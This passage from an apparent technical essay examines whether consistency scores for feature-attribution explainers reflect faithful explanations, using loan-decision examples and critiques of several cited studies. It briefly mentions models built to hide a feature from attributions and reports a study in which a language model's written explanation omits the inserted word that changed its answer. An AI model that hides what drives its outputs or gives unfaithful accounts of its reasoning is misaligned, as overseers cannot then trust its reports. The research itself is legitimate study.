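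They tested four explainers on four image networks, with about 70,000 images from three datasets. They altered each image in five ways: rotating it by 15 degrees, shifting it by 20 pixels, brightening it, adding random noise, and compressing it heavily as a JPEG. For each retained pair, they averaged three scores. The first is structural similarity, which compares patterns within small windows of the two attribution maps. The second is rank correlation, and the third is the overlap between the top 100 of the map's 150,528 values. The results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were as follows:

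| Explainer | Structural similarity | Rank score | Top-100 overlap | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The rank scores look better than the correlations behind them because the benchmark rescales each correlation ρ to (ρ + 1) / 2 before averaging. Two unrelated rankings therefore score 0.5. The combined scores match their components only if the rank column uses this scale, so LIME's 0.582 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. That is close to no correlation, although Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe LIME's ranking as comparatively well preserved. The overlap score is the number of values shared by both top 100s divided by the number that appear in either, so Integrated Gradients' 0.060 means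 it kept only about 11 of its top 100 values. Grad-CAM kept about 48.

A low consistency score may reflect the explainer more than the model. The explainers ranked in the same order on all three datasets, and the choice of explainer affected the score about twice as much as the choice of network.

The abstract adds that without the filter, "up to 99%" of the pairs would involve changed predictions. That figure comes from CIFAR-10 and COCO, and the networks were not fine-tuned on either dataset. The CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, and the benchmark enlarged them sevenfold for networks trained on ordinary photographs. For COCO, it replaced each network's final layer with a new one for 80 categories, apparently without training it. Predictions that are close to random change easily, so the 99% figure is a poor guide to how often a properly trained model's predictions change.

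The two tables of retention rates also contradict each other. One sorts the rates by type of alteration and the other by dataset, but both cover the same tests and should have the same average. The first averages 13.5% and the second 34.6%. ImageNet's rate in the second table is 63.3%, but the highest rates in the first average only 40.8% across the five alterations. Leaving ImageNet out of the first table would not reconcile them, because the other two datasets average 20.2% in the second, which is still above 13.5%.

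The paper also states that every test retained at least 553 pairs. But its highest retention rate for shifted images is 0.6%, which would leave at most about 240 pairs from the 40,000 ImageNet images. Grad-CAM's scores also seem inconsistent, since the text gives 0.790 as its lowest ImageNet score for any of the four networks, while the table's average is 0.722. The filter is a good idea and the ranking of explainers may well be right, but the exact scores need checking.

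The filter is also loose. If the model estimates a 40% risk of default for Omar and 26% for a copy, the lender refuses both, so the pair would count as unchanged. A stricter filter would also limit how far the probability can move. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar leave open how much that would change the scores.

### The choice of test

A test can also produce a low score by comparing the wrong things. If someone rotates a photograph of a dog by 15 degrees, a good attribution map should rotate with the dog. According to its formulas, the benchmark compares the maps from before and after the rotation position by position, so it would count that correct rotation as instability. Rotating the second map back before comparing them would be fairer.

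Grad-CAM is less affected by this problem because its maps start as a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell is 32 pixels wide, so a 20-pixel shift is smaller than one cell. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the coarse grid absorbs small changes.

They found lower average scores for rotation and shifting (0.497) than for brightness and noise (0.557), and concluded that tests using only noise overestimate how stable explanations are. They acknowledge that so few shifted or brightened images passed the filter that this is mostly a comparison between rotation and noise. Misaligned maps could explain some or all of the difference.

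The score also depends on how many top features are compared. Copy B's overlap was 0% for k = 1 and 100% for k = 2. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) proposes calculating such a metric at many cut-offs and measuring the share of them that lie on a plateau, where the result hardly changes. A conclusion that holds only at the top 10% of features deserves little weight. The paper then divides all the results into thirds and labels them low, medium or high, so "high" only means more stable than most of the others tested.

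The explainer's settings can have the same effect. Occlusion is an explainer that covers part of an image and measures how the model's output changes. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from satellite radar images, notes that occlusion's attributions shift with its settings. An auditor who changes a default setting between two audits could record a drop in consistency even though the model is the same.

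#### Testing the metrics themselves

Testers can check a stability metric on explanations whose stability they already know. *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) does this for max-sensitivity, which takes the largest change among neighbours, and average-sensitivity, which takes the average change.

The first test used a decision tree trained on 50,000 artificial images of simple shapes. A decision tree makes its prediction through a series of yes-or-no splits, so the features it used can be read directly from its path. Max-sensitivity and average-sensitivity both gave these explanations a perfect score of 0.000. The second test replaced the explanations and predictions with random noise. The researchers expected a score of 1.0, but max-sensitivity was 0.011 and average-sensitivity was 0.010, so they called both metrics unreliable.

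This alarming result probably reflects one implementation of max-sensitivity, not the formula. Max-sensitivity has no upper limit, so there is no particular reason to expect a score of 1.0. Under the formula, two independent noise maps with 100 pixels each would differ by about √200 ≈ 14, and larger maps by more. A score of 0.011 suggests that the software rescaled the differences or compared maps that shared most of their noise. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the score to a rule that includes only neighbours with similar predictions, but the formula they print selects neighbours by the distance between inputs.

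The first test is also easy to pass, because small changes to an input usually leave it on the same path through the tree, so the explanation is unchanged.

Evaluators should run a random explainer through the same software before interpreting a score. Omar's max-sensitivity of 0.17 would look very poor if random explanations scored 0.2 and quite good if they scored 14.

### A model that works differently nearby

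Sometimes the explanation changes because the model relies on different features for two similar inputs, despite giving both the same prediction. The tester can check this without an explainer. Suppose the model gives Omar and copy B the same 40% risk, and replacing the debt ratio with a typical value lowers Omar's risk by 15 points but copy B's by only 11. Then the model relies less on the debt ratio for copy B, and a smaller attribution is correct. If both risks fall by 15 points, the tester should look for another cause.

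Comparing the two drops with each other is better than comparing them with the attributions, because the drop from replacing a feature can differ from its Shapley value when features interact. For Dana's debt ratio, the drop is 20 points and the Shapley value is 17. Repeating the replacement with a typical income would show whether an interaction explains the difference between the two applicants.

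If the reasons behind the model's decisions really do change over a distance of 0.1, the explainer is correct to show the change. The lender may still want a different model, since it is hard to justify giving two almost identical applicants different reasons. But replacing the explainer with a smoother one would only hide the problem.

### Data that do not settle which feature matters

If the lender retrains its model and the most important feature switches from debt ratio to income with no change in accuracy, retraining consistency is low. This can happen even if both models pass every stability test.

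A low consistency score usually results from correlated features. If a lender records income both before and after tax, one model could put all its weight on the first figure, another on the second, and a third could split it equally. Their predictions would be almost identical, so the training data would provide little basis for choosing between them. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, in which many different models perform almost equally well, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

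Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this puts a limit on any ranking of features by importance. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first has the larger attribution in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model. This is a demand for retraining consistency, so it differs from stability as the term is used elsewhere here.
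- It is complete if it has no ties.

The proof assumes that for some pair of features, such as income and debt ratio, one model gives the larger attribution to income and another gives it to the debt ratio. It then goes as follows:

1. Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it has no ties, it must put one of the two features first. Say it puts income first.
2. Because the ranking is the same for every model, income also comes first for the model that relies more on the debt ratio.
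3. But to be faithful to that model, the ranking must put the debt ratio first, which is a contradiction.
4. If the ranking had put the debt ratio first, the same contradiction would arise with the other model.

So no ranking can have all three properties. The proof requires only two models that disagree. Correlation and near-equal accuracy explain why such models exist and why the lender has no good reason to choose between them.

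Caraker and colleagues support the assumption by considering what happens when two features are swapped. Suppose exchanging the features leaves the data statistically unchanged, and a model relies more on the first than the second. Swapping the two inputs before they reach the model creates a new model that is just as accurate on average but relies more on the second.

Real features are rarely so symmetrical. For asymmetrical features, Caraker and colleagues estimate how often a retrained model reverses the usual order as Φ(−Δ/σ). Δ is the average gap between the two attributions, σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models, and Φ is the same bell-curve share as before. If the average gap is zero, both orders are equally likely. If it equals one standard deviation, about 16% of models reverse the order, and if it equals two, about 2% do.

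If two models rely on different features, their explanations should differ. The theorem therefore does not show that SHAP makes mistakes, and Caraker and colleagues say explicitly that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each model. In the case the theorem describes, an explainer could become consistent only by misdescribing one of the models or by declaring a tie, so low retraining consistency does not prove that an explainer is bad.

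#### How common the problem is

To see how often this happens, Caraker and colleagues took 77 public datasets and trained 20 models on each, changing only the random seed. The models were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They called a dataset unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 reversed order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

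The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers. They checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, but Lean cannot verify the survey. The rankings are global, meaning they use each feature's average importance over many cases, so the 68% is not the share of applicants who would get a different reason after retraining. One unstable pair of minor features is enough for a dataset to count toward the 68%.

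Caraker and colleagues call the 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models will often miss a pair that reverses 10% of the time. They put the chance of catching such a pair at 60% in one place and 32% in another, and their calculation supports 32%. But by the same calculation, a pair that truly reverses only 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the threshold by luck. In a dataset with 30 such pairs, if they varied independently, the chance that at least one would exceed it is about 90%. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 68%.

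A separate experiment shows how to distinguish this cause from sampling noise. On a breast-cancer dataset with 435 pairs of features, Caraker and colleagues ran KernelSHAP repeatedly on one neural network and found unstable orderings for 11% of the pairs. Using 200 background cases instead of 50 reduced this to 4%. When they compared 20 separately trained networks, 87% of the pairs were unstable, and more sampling would have done little to stabilize most of them.

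Requiring the models to be closer in accuracy may not make their explanations agree much more. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that on image datasets, agreement between explanations barely changed with the strictness of the accuracy requirement. The source of randomness mattered more. Varying only a network's random starting weights produced fewer near-optimal models, but their attributions often differed markedly.

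Changing the type of model has a similar effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared different types of model on 20 datasets, using only cases where two models made the same prediction. In 76.8% of these comparisons, the models differed in at least one of their top three features, and in 8.0% they shared none. In some cases sex was among the top three for logistic regression, a weighted-sum model, but not for boosted trees. An auditor checking for sex discrimination could therefore reach different conclusions about two models that made the same decision.

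#### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains perhaps 25 models with different random seeds, averages the size of each feature's SHAP values across them, and treats features as tied when the average difference is too small to trust. The test statistic is

Z = average gap / (standard deviation of the gap / √M)

where M is the number of models. Suppose 25 retrained loan models give income an average importance of 0.30 and the debt ratio 0.28, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.10. Then Z = 0.02 / (0.10 / 5) = 1, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the lender would report a tie. If the gap of 0.02 were real, getting the order right 95% of the time would take about 68 models.

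On artificial data with correlated features, averaging 25 models cut the rate of reversals from 16–19% to 3–4%, although the paper's summary claims a rate below 1%. The hardest pair in the breast-cancer data still reversed 29.8% of the time with 25 models and needed 50 to become stable.

DASH leaves the model that refused Dana in place, but its average describes what models trained in this way tend to rely on, and no longer describes that particular model. If the deployed model uses the debt ratio heavily and almost ignores income, a report that the two matter equally is accurate about the training process but wrong about Dana's refusal. The deployed model ranks a group of five interchangeable features in one of 120 possible orders, and DASH discards the information about which order it is.

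Caraker and colleagues recognise this, and for purposes such as debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting that model's own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, alongside the average. This seems right for applicants too, since the lender refused Dana based on one model's output.

### When explainers disagree

A tester can also get a low score by comparing two explainers on the same model and input. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explainers disagree about the same prediction. They mostly used "disagreement" to mean a difference in the top features, their order or their direction. Nearly all thought comparing the raw numbers was pointless, because LIME and SHAP use different scales.

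Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based explainers on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of this disagreement, because they used enough samples for the results to settle, or far more than earlier work recommended.

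On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both worked with large patches. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked with single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

The pattern of disagreement on the tables suggests that the methods disagree because they measure different things. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two groups disagreed with each other. A gradient measures how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly, while Integrated Gradients measures the feature's contribution relative to a baseline. In the weighted-sum loan model, where each point of debt ratio adds 0.6 points of risk, an applicant with exactly the average ratio has a gradient of 0.6 but a contribution of zero relative to that average, and both figures are correct.

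*Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore argues that disagreement is informative only if the explainers share the choices that define what they measure, including the baseline and how they handle absent features. Its protocol for investigating a disagreement first checks that both explainers explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. A lender who skips this step might compare an explanation of Dana's 40% with an explanation of its logit and blame the model for the difference.

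*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explainers to the choice of values for absent features and the choice of how to share out the effect of an interaction. Even without interactions, correlated inputs can make explainers disagree about a feature that enters the model as a simple weighted term. The method looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree. For example, two explainers might agree about applicants with little debt and disagree only where debt and income interact. Finding these regions is more useful than calculating an average agreement score because it shows which applicants' explanations need a closer look.

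People often have no principled procedure for choosing between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 academics and industry practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite explainer, or did not know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that explainers agree about it. This could produce a simpler model that is easier to explain. But when the developer has optimised for agreement, a high agreement score is weaker evidence that the explanations are right.

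## What a high consistency score can mean

An explainer can get a perfect stability score by giving every input the same explanation. Suppose the lender's software tells every applicant that the decision was based 50% on debt ratio, 30% on income and 20% on years employed. The local Lipschitz ratio and max-sensitivity are then both 0, and the cosine similarity, rank correlation and top-k overlap are all 1. Repeatability is also perfect because the software draws no random samples, and retraining consistency is perfect because the explanations don't depend on the model. Lena's 30 points all came from her years employed, but her letter lists debt ratio as the main factor.

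A constant explanation can still be correct. In a weighted-sum model, for instance, the gradient is the same for every input and gives each feature's effect. So a perfect consistency score can come from an accurate description of the model or from three made-up numbers. Premise 2, that consistent explanations describe the model's real reasons, does not distinguish between these cases.

### The constant explainer in an experiment

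Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, put a constant explainer through their own consistency measure, the Explanation Reliability Index. Each part of the index has the form

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

where Δ, the drift, is the average distance between an explanation and the explanation after some small change. The change can be noise in the input, a duplicated feature, a new version of the model, or a step to the next moment in a time series. A score of 1 is perfect. For Omar's two altered copies, the attributions moved by 0.07 and 0.17, which average 0.12, so his score for input noise would be 1 / 1.12 ≈ 0.89.

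Sengupta and colleagues also gave each explainer a usefulness score, an R² based on the features it ranked highest. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average. Of the four explainers below, one is the constant explainer and another is gradient-times-input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. The other two appear to be an explanation that depends only on the label and one that gives every input the average attributions.

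| Explainer | Drift over time | Temporal reliability | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 3.87 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Label only | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Average attributions | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Constant | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is "necessary but not sufficient" for a useful explanation. The constant explainer in the last row supports "not sufficient", since it is perfectly reliable and useless. But the least reliable explainer, in the first row, was the most useful, which counts against reliability being necessary. From each row to the next, usefulness falls while reliability rises or stays the same.

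The temporal reliability of 0.21 may not be strong evidence of instability either. A drift of 3.87 is too large to be a cosine distance, which cannot exceed 2, so the score must depend on the size of the attributions. Dividing every attribution by 100 would raise the score from 0.21 to 0.96 without changing the order of the features, and therefore their usefulness.

Some of the other results are hard to accept as measurements. Random attributions drifted less over time than those of Integrated Gradients, SHAP or two other standard explainers on brain recordings, smartphone movement data and Norwegian electricity demand. Their temporal reliability was above 0.99 on all three datasets. Yet under input noise, they drifted more than any other method's, by between 6 and 33. One of SHAP's drift values is negative, which is impossible for a distance.

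The Mutual Correlation Impact Ratio, which Sengupta and colleagues introduced in earlier work, scores best. It has zero drift in every test on all three datasets, but according to a footnote the drift is zero "by construction", so the perfect score follows from the definition and is not an experimental finding. They distinguish the method from a constant explainer because its explanations depend on the input. However, zero drift over time means that the distance measure detected no change in the explanation from one moment to the next, and a constant explainer would produce the same result.

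A more ordinary explainer can also be highly consistent but of doubtful faithfulness. For an image network trained on CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients scored 0.99 for consistency both under input noise and across versions of the network. Sengupta and colleagues then deleted pixels in order of importance. If the attributions were right, the network's confidence should have fallen steadily, but it did not. They suspect that the explanations concentrate on edges and textures. The deletion test is not conclusive, because images with missing pixels are unlike those the network trained on, but it pointed to a possible problem that the consistency scores did not show.

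The proposed remedy is to require some evidence of usefulness alongside the reliability score. A lender could start by checking that Dana and Lena get different explanations, which takes much less work.

### Measures that penalize a constant explanation

Some measures of consistency do penalize the constant explainer. Dasgupta and colleagues' measure, which asks whether inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction, does so only partly. Suppose the lender approves 90% of applicants. Under a constant explanation, everyone shares an explanation with everyone else, so each approved applicant scores 0.9 and each refused applicant scores 0.1. The average is

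0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

An explanation that contains no information can score 0.82, which looks respectable, because its score depends entirely on how lopsided the decisions are. It would score 0.5 with equal numbers of approvals and refusals, and 0.98 with 99% approvals. An auditor should therefore compare the reported score with the score a constant explanation would get on the same decisions.

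Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, offer a stricter measure. They train five networks of similar accuracy, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time. For each image, they compare the explanation from the network that did not train on it with the explanations from the networks that did. They then sort the distances between explanations by whether both networks classified the image correctly or only one did.

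Their first score, MeGe, is 1 / (1 + the average distance in the first set), so it is higher when explanations change less after retraining. Their second score, ReCo, measures how well a threshold separates the two sets, with small distances where the networks agree and large ones where they contradict each other. Perfect separation scores 1. A constant explainer gets a perfect MeGe because every distance is zero, but it scores 0 on ReCo because no threshold can separate two sets of zeros.

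The two scores can diverge for real explainers as well. These are results for networks trained on 50 classes of ImageNet photographs:

| Explainer | MeGe | ReCo |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Plain gradients | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.36 | 0.02 |

RISE hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes. SmoothGrad did well in Yeh and colleagues' and Agarwal and colleagues' tests of stability under small input changes, but here its explanations of the two networks differed about as much when both were right as when they contradicted each other. So an explainer can be very stable across similar inputs while its explanations hardly reflect whether two models disagree.

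That result depends on the network, however. On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad's ReCo rose from 0.15 with ordinary networks to 0.90 with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than the input does. ReCo itself also has weaknesses. Two networks might both rely on an animal's pointed ears, but one might classify it as a fox and the other as a cat. Identical heat maps would then be faithful to both networks, but ReCo would count them as inconsistent. Fel and colleagues also measure distance as 1 minus the absolute value of the rank correlation. This formula treats a ranking and its exact reverse as identical, because their correlation is −1.

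### Faithful explanations that have to jump

So far, the problem has been that unfaithful explanations can be stable. It is also possible for a faithful explanation to be unstable. Consider a model with three inputs:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₂ if x₁ is positive, and x₃ otherwise

A lender might use a model like this if it judged established workers on their debts and new workers on their income. The inputs (0.01, 5, 5) and (−0.01, 5, 5) lie on either side of the boundary. The output is 5 for both, so no filter for changed predictions would exclude the pair. But the model uses only x₂ for the first and only x₃ for the second, and a faithful explanation must show that difference.

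The gradient changes from (0, 1, 0) at the first input to (0, 0, 1) at the second, a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41. The inputs are 0.02 apart, so the Lipschitz ratio is about 71.

Shapley values also jump. With a baseline of (−1, 0, 0), they are (0, 2.5, 2.5) for the first input and (0, 0, 5) for the second. The first attribution is split between x₂ and x₃ because x₁ is negative at the baseline, where the model uses x₃, so some orderings add x₃ before x₁ switches the model to x₂. For the second input, x₁ stays negative in every ordering, so x₂ never affects the output.

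SmoothGrad would get a much better stability score but describe the model less accurately. Suppose the noise it adds to x₁ has a standard deviation of 0.1. About 54% of the noisy copies of the first input fall on the positive side, so the averaged gradient is roughly (0, 0.54, 0.46). For the second input, it is roughly (0, 0.46, 0.54). The Lipschitz ratio drops from 71 to less than 6, but the explanation now gives x₂ and x₃ nearly equal weight, although the model used only one of them in each case.

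The smoothed explanation is misleading for an applicant who wants to know which feature counted in her own case. It is arguably a correct description of how the model behaves on average for inputs near hers, which may be useful to a developer.

Stability can also conflict with practical advice. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven that attributions which vary continuously can fail to show people how to change a decision. The failures occur near the decision boundary, where the right direction of change switches. Advice often matters most for loan applicants near the boundary, since a small improvement could get them approved.

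None of this makes instability a good sign. If a model is smooth around Omar's application, a faithful attribution should be smooth there too.

### One explanation, two models

Even a stable attribution that correctly follows its own definition can leave out what the reader most wants to know. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for explainers with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients share:

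- An explainer is complete if the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions with one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have if its function were the entire model.

Suppose two loan models each start from the typical applicant's 10% and add some points for income and some for the debt ratio. Both add 13 points for Dana's income. They treat the debt ratio differently:

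| Debt ratio | Points added by model A | Points added by model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (typical) | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 13.6 | 22 |
| 42% | 15 | 20 |
| 45% (Dana) | 17 | 17 |

Model A adds risk points steadily as the debt ratio rises. Model B adds them faster up to a ratio of 40% and then subtracts some, perhaps because the few applicants with very high ratios in the training data happened to repay. Both models give Dana a 40% risk of default, and any complete and linear explainer attributes 13 points to her income and 17 to her debt ratio in both. But if she cuts her ratio to 42%, model A lowers her risk to 38% and model B raises it to 43%.

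A stability check would not distinguish the models. Near Dana, a one-point change in the debt ratio moves its attribution by 0.68 points in model A and 1 point in model B, so both explanations are quite stable. The tester's raw data do show the difference, because the software computes the score by explaining neighbours with slightly lower debt ratios, and their attributions go down in model A and up in model B. But the stability formula keeps only the size of the change and discards its direction.

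#### The theorem

The general result concerns anyone who looks at attributions and tries to decide between two descriptions of how a model behaves near a given input. For example, the output might rise with the debt ratio or fall with it. The theorem has two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously over a range around the input, and the baseline includes some values outside that range.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that follow either description inside the range and consist of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

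For any rule that chooses between the two descriptions using only complete and linear attributions, it follows that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the chance that the rule is right when the first description is true, and sensitivity is the chance that it is right when the second is true. Both are for the worst model that fits the description. A coin flip gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

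The proof generalizes the example of Dana's debt ratio:

1. Pick any behaviour inside the range and any value for the attribution.
2. The attribution depends partly on the model's output at baseline values outside the range. Adjusting the model out there can therefore bring the attribution to the chosen value without affecting the behaviour inside.
3. Do this for both descriptions, using the same attribution value. The result is two models with the same attribution and different behaviour.
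4. The rule sees identical attributions and treats both models alike. If it has a 70% chance of being right about one, it has a 30% chance of being right about the other.

A positive attribution therefore does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a zero attribution does not imply that the feature has no effect. If a model's output rises and then returns to its baseline level as the feature changes, the attribution is zero even though the model is sensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results.

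#### How far the theorem reaches

The main limitation is that this worst-case result shows only that the rule would fail for some model, and a lender's actual model may be nothing like that one. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with a result about averages and with experiments.

The result about averages concerns models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The claim is that, at x = 1, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of these models. However, the stated conditions are incomplete. They require the average of xⁿ over the baseline to lie between 0.5 and 1, which is true of a baseline fixed at 0.8 with n = 2. In that case the attribution is 0.36a − 0.2 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs differ only when a is between 0.50 and 0.56, which covers about 2% of models. The claimed range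 is correct if the baseline values also average zero.

The experiments are more persuasive. Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each, they trained 10 neural networks and explained 20 test cases. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the network's output. They then tested whether attributions could predict whether increasing the feature raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

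SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because the networks were fairly simple and the questions were about small changes. On images, every method was close to random guessing. The results for Integrated Gradients also depended on the choice of baseline, and the researchers saw no way to know the right one in advance.

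The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. It also does not apply when the model is known to be a weighted sum, since attributions then recover its behaviour exactly. Dana's 17 points still correctly measure how much the model adds for her debt ratio compared with a typical applicant's, but they don't answer her question about what would happen if she paid down some of her debt.

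The reliable way to answer that question is to run the model on altered applications. Suppose the estimated risk cannot change by more than one percentage point for each point of debt ratio. By the paper's formula, five random queries within a range of five points have a 92% chance of detecting an effect of one point or more. Testing 10 features together to the same standard takes about 20,000 queries. For Dana's single question, querying the model is easier than interpreting an attribution.

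### Tests that change the model

Altering the model exposes a constant explainer, because its explanation stays the same. Adebayo and colleagues popularized this test in 2018 with their sanity checks for saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that matter to an image network. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which produces crisp outlines of objects, hardly did. The outlines therefore could not have depended much on what the network had learned.

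Later work disputed what these results mean. An explainer that returns random noise passes easily because its maps are different every time. Failing doesn't prove that an explainer is unfaithful, either. In 2023, Binder and colleagues argued that strong signals from the lower layers often survive when only the upper layers are randomized, so even a faithful map should keep some resemblance to the original. The tests are now best seen as a way to catch explainers that ignore the model, and they cannot rank the explainers that pass.

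Fel and colleagues used a gentler version to validate their scores. Across 175 networks, they added noise to 5%, 10% or 30% of the layers, or trained on data with the same proportions of wrong labels. MeGe and ReCo fell for every explainer as the damage increased. A separate fidelity score, which measures whether hiding the important pixels changes the output, stayed about the same. That makes sense, because an explainer can still describe a damaged network accurately. A drop in MeGe or ReCo can therefore come from a worse model, even when the explainer is just as faithful as before.

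Fel and colleagues also found that gradient-times-input had a MeGe of 0.50, compared with 0.40 for plain gradients, and they attribute such gains to the input itself. Suppose an input has the values (100, 10, 1), and two networks have gradients of (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 1), so they are most sensitive to different features. Multiplying by the input gives (100, 20, 3) and (200, 30, 1). Both explanations now rank the features in the same order, but only because the input's values, which have nothing to do with either network, dominate the result.

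Deliberate concealment is a further possibility, since researchers have built models whose attributions hide a feature that the models use.

### The case for consistency as evidence

Defenders of consistency can accept the constant explainer as a counterexample and still argue that nobody would deploy one. Their best argument starts from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's finding that LIME and SHAP explanations can change drastically even when the model's behaviour barely does. Most models don't constantly switch which features they use. If a model behaves smoothly for inputs close to Omar's and the explainer gives two very different accounts of that behaviour, at least one is probably wrong. A stable explainer avoids that error, so on this view stability should raise our confidence that its explanations are faithful.

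Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that robust explanations should help uncover faithful ones, and they cite earlier work in which robustness did well as a criterion for faithfulness. They reason that an explanation that reflects how the model works should keep holding as conditions change, while one that fits only by coincidence should eventually fail. If several robust methods point to the same mechanism, their agreement is further evidence.

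Sengupta and colleagues also report results that favour the defenders. They measured the stability of seven explainers on artificial data with known causes, and separately used each explainer to pick features for forecasting Norwegian electricity demand. The explainers ranked in the same order on both. Integrated Gradients came first, with a stability of 0.99 and an R² of 0.72, and random attributions came last, with 0.75 and 0.10. Seven is a small sample, and the same paper's comparison of the constant explainer with gradient-times-input suggests the opposite. Still, among explainers that people might use, the more stable ones may well be more useful.

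How much a pass should raise our confidence depends on how often unfaithful explainers pass. Suppose half of the explainers a lender might choose are faithful, and 90% of those pass the stability check. If only 30% of the unfaithful ones pass, a pass raises the probability of faithfulness from 50% to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%

That is useful evidence. But if vendors have smoothed their explainers until they pass, 90% of the unfaithful ones might pass as well. The probability then stays at 50%, and the lender learns nothing from the check. So the defenders' argument works best when nobody has chosen or adjusted the explainer to pass, which becomes less likely once a regulator or customer asks for the score.

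Lee and colleagues also use "robustness" to mean something different from what a stability check measures. Their main example is a neuron in a translation model that makes the Spanish word for "doctor" masculine. In the imagined training data, every doctor is male and every male person mentioned is a doctor. The neuron could be responding to the profession, which would be a bias, or to a sign that the person is male, which would not. Both interpretations fit sentences like those in the training data equally well, and small changes in wording would not show which is correct. To find out, someone has to test sentences in which only one of these features is present, such as one about a man who is not a doctor.

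A loan model could have the same ambiguity. If every applicant with a high debt ratio in the data also has a low income, a perfectly stable explanation might attribute a decision to the debt ratio when the model is responding to income. Altering all of Omar's inputs by a tiny amount is unlikely to expose the error, but testing an application with a high debt ratio and a high income might.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They write that both interpretations of the neuron are reproducible, and that the only way to decide between them is to test their different predictions about unfamiliar sentences. They call falsifiability and reproducibility "necessary but not sufficient" for acting on an interpretation. Their position is more cautious than premise 2, because the consistency they defend extends to unfamiliar cases and they still want an explanation to make predictions that could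 turn out wrong.

### When a score carries information about the model

A definition from research on language models helps identify which consistency scores are informative. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models' written explanations mention what actually influenced their answers. They inserted a random word into a question, recorded whether the answer changed, and checked whether the explanation mentioned the word. One question asked whether a text about a man sweeping the ground near a building implied that he was outdoors. The model was 99.8% confident that the text left the matter open. When the word "greyish" was added to describe the building, the model became 93.8% confident that he was outdoors, but its explanation did not mention the word.

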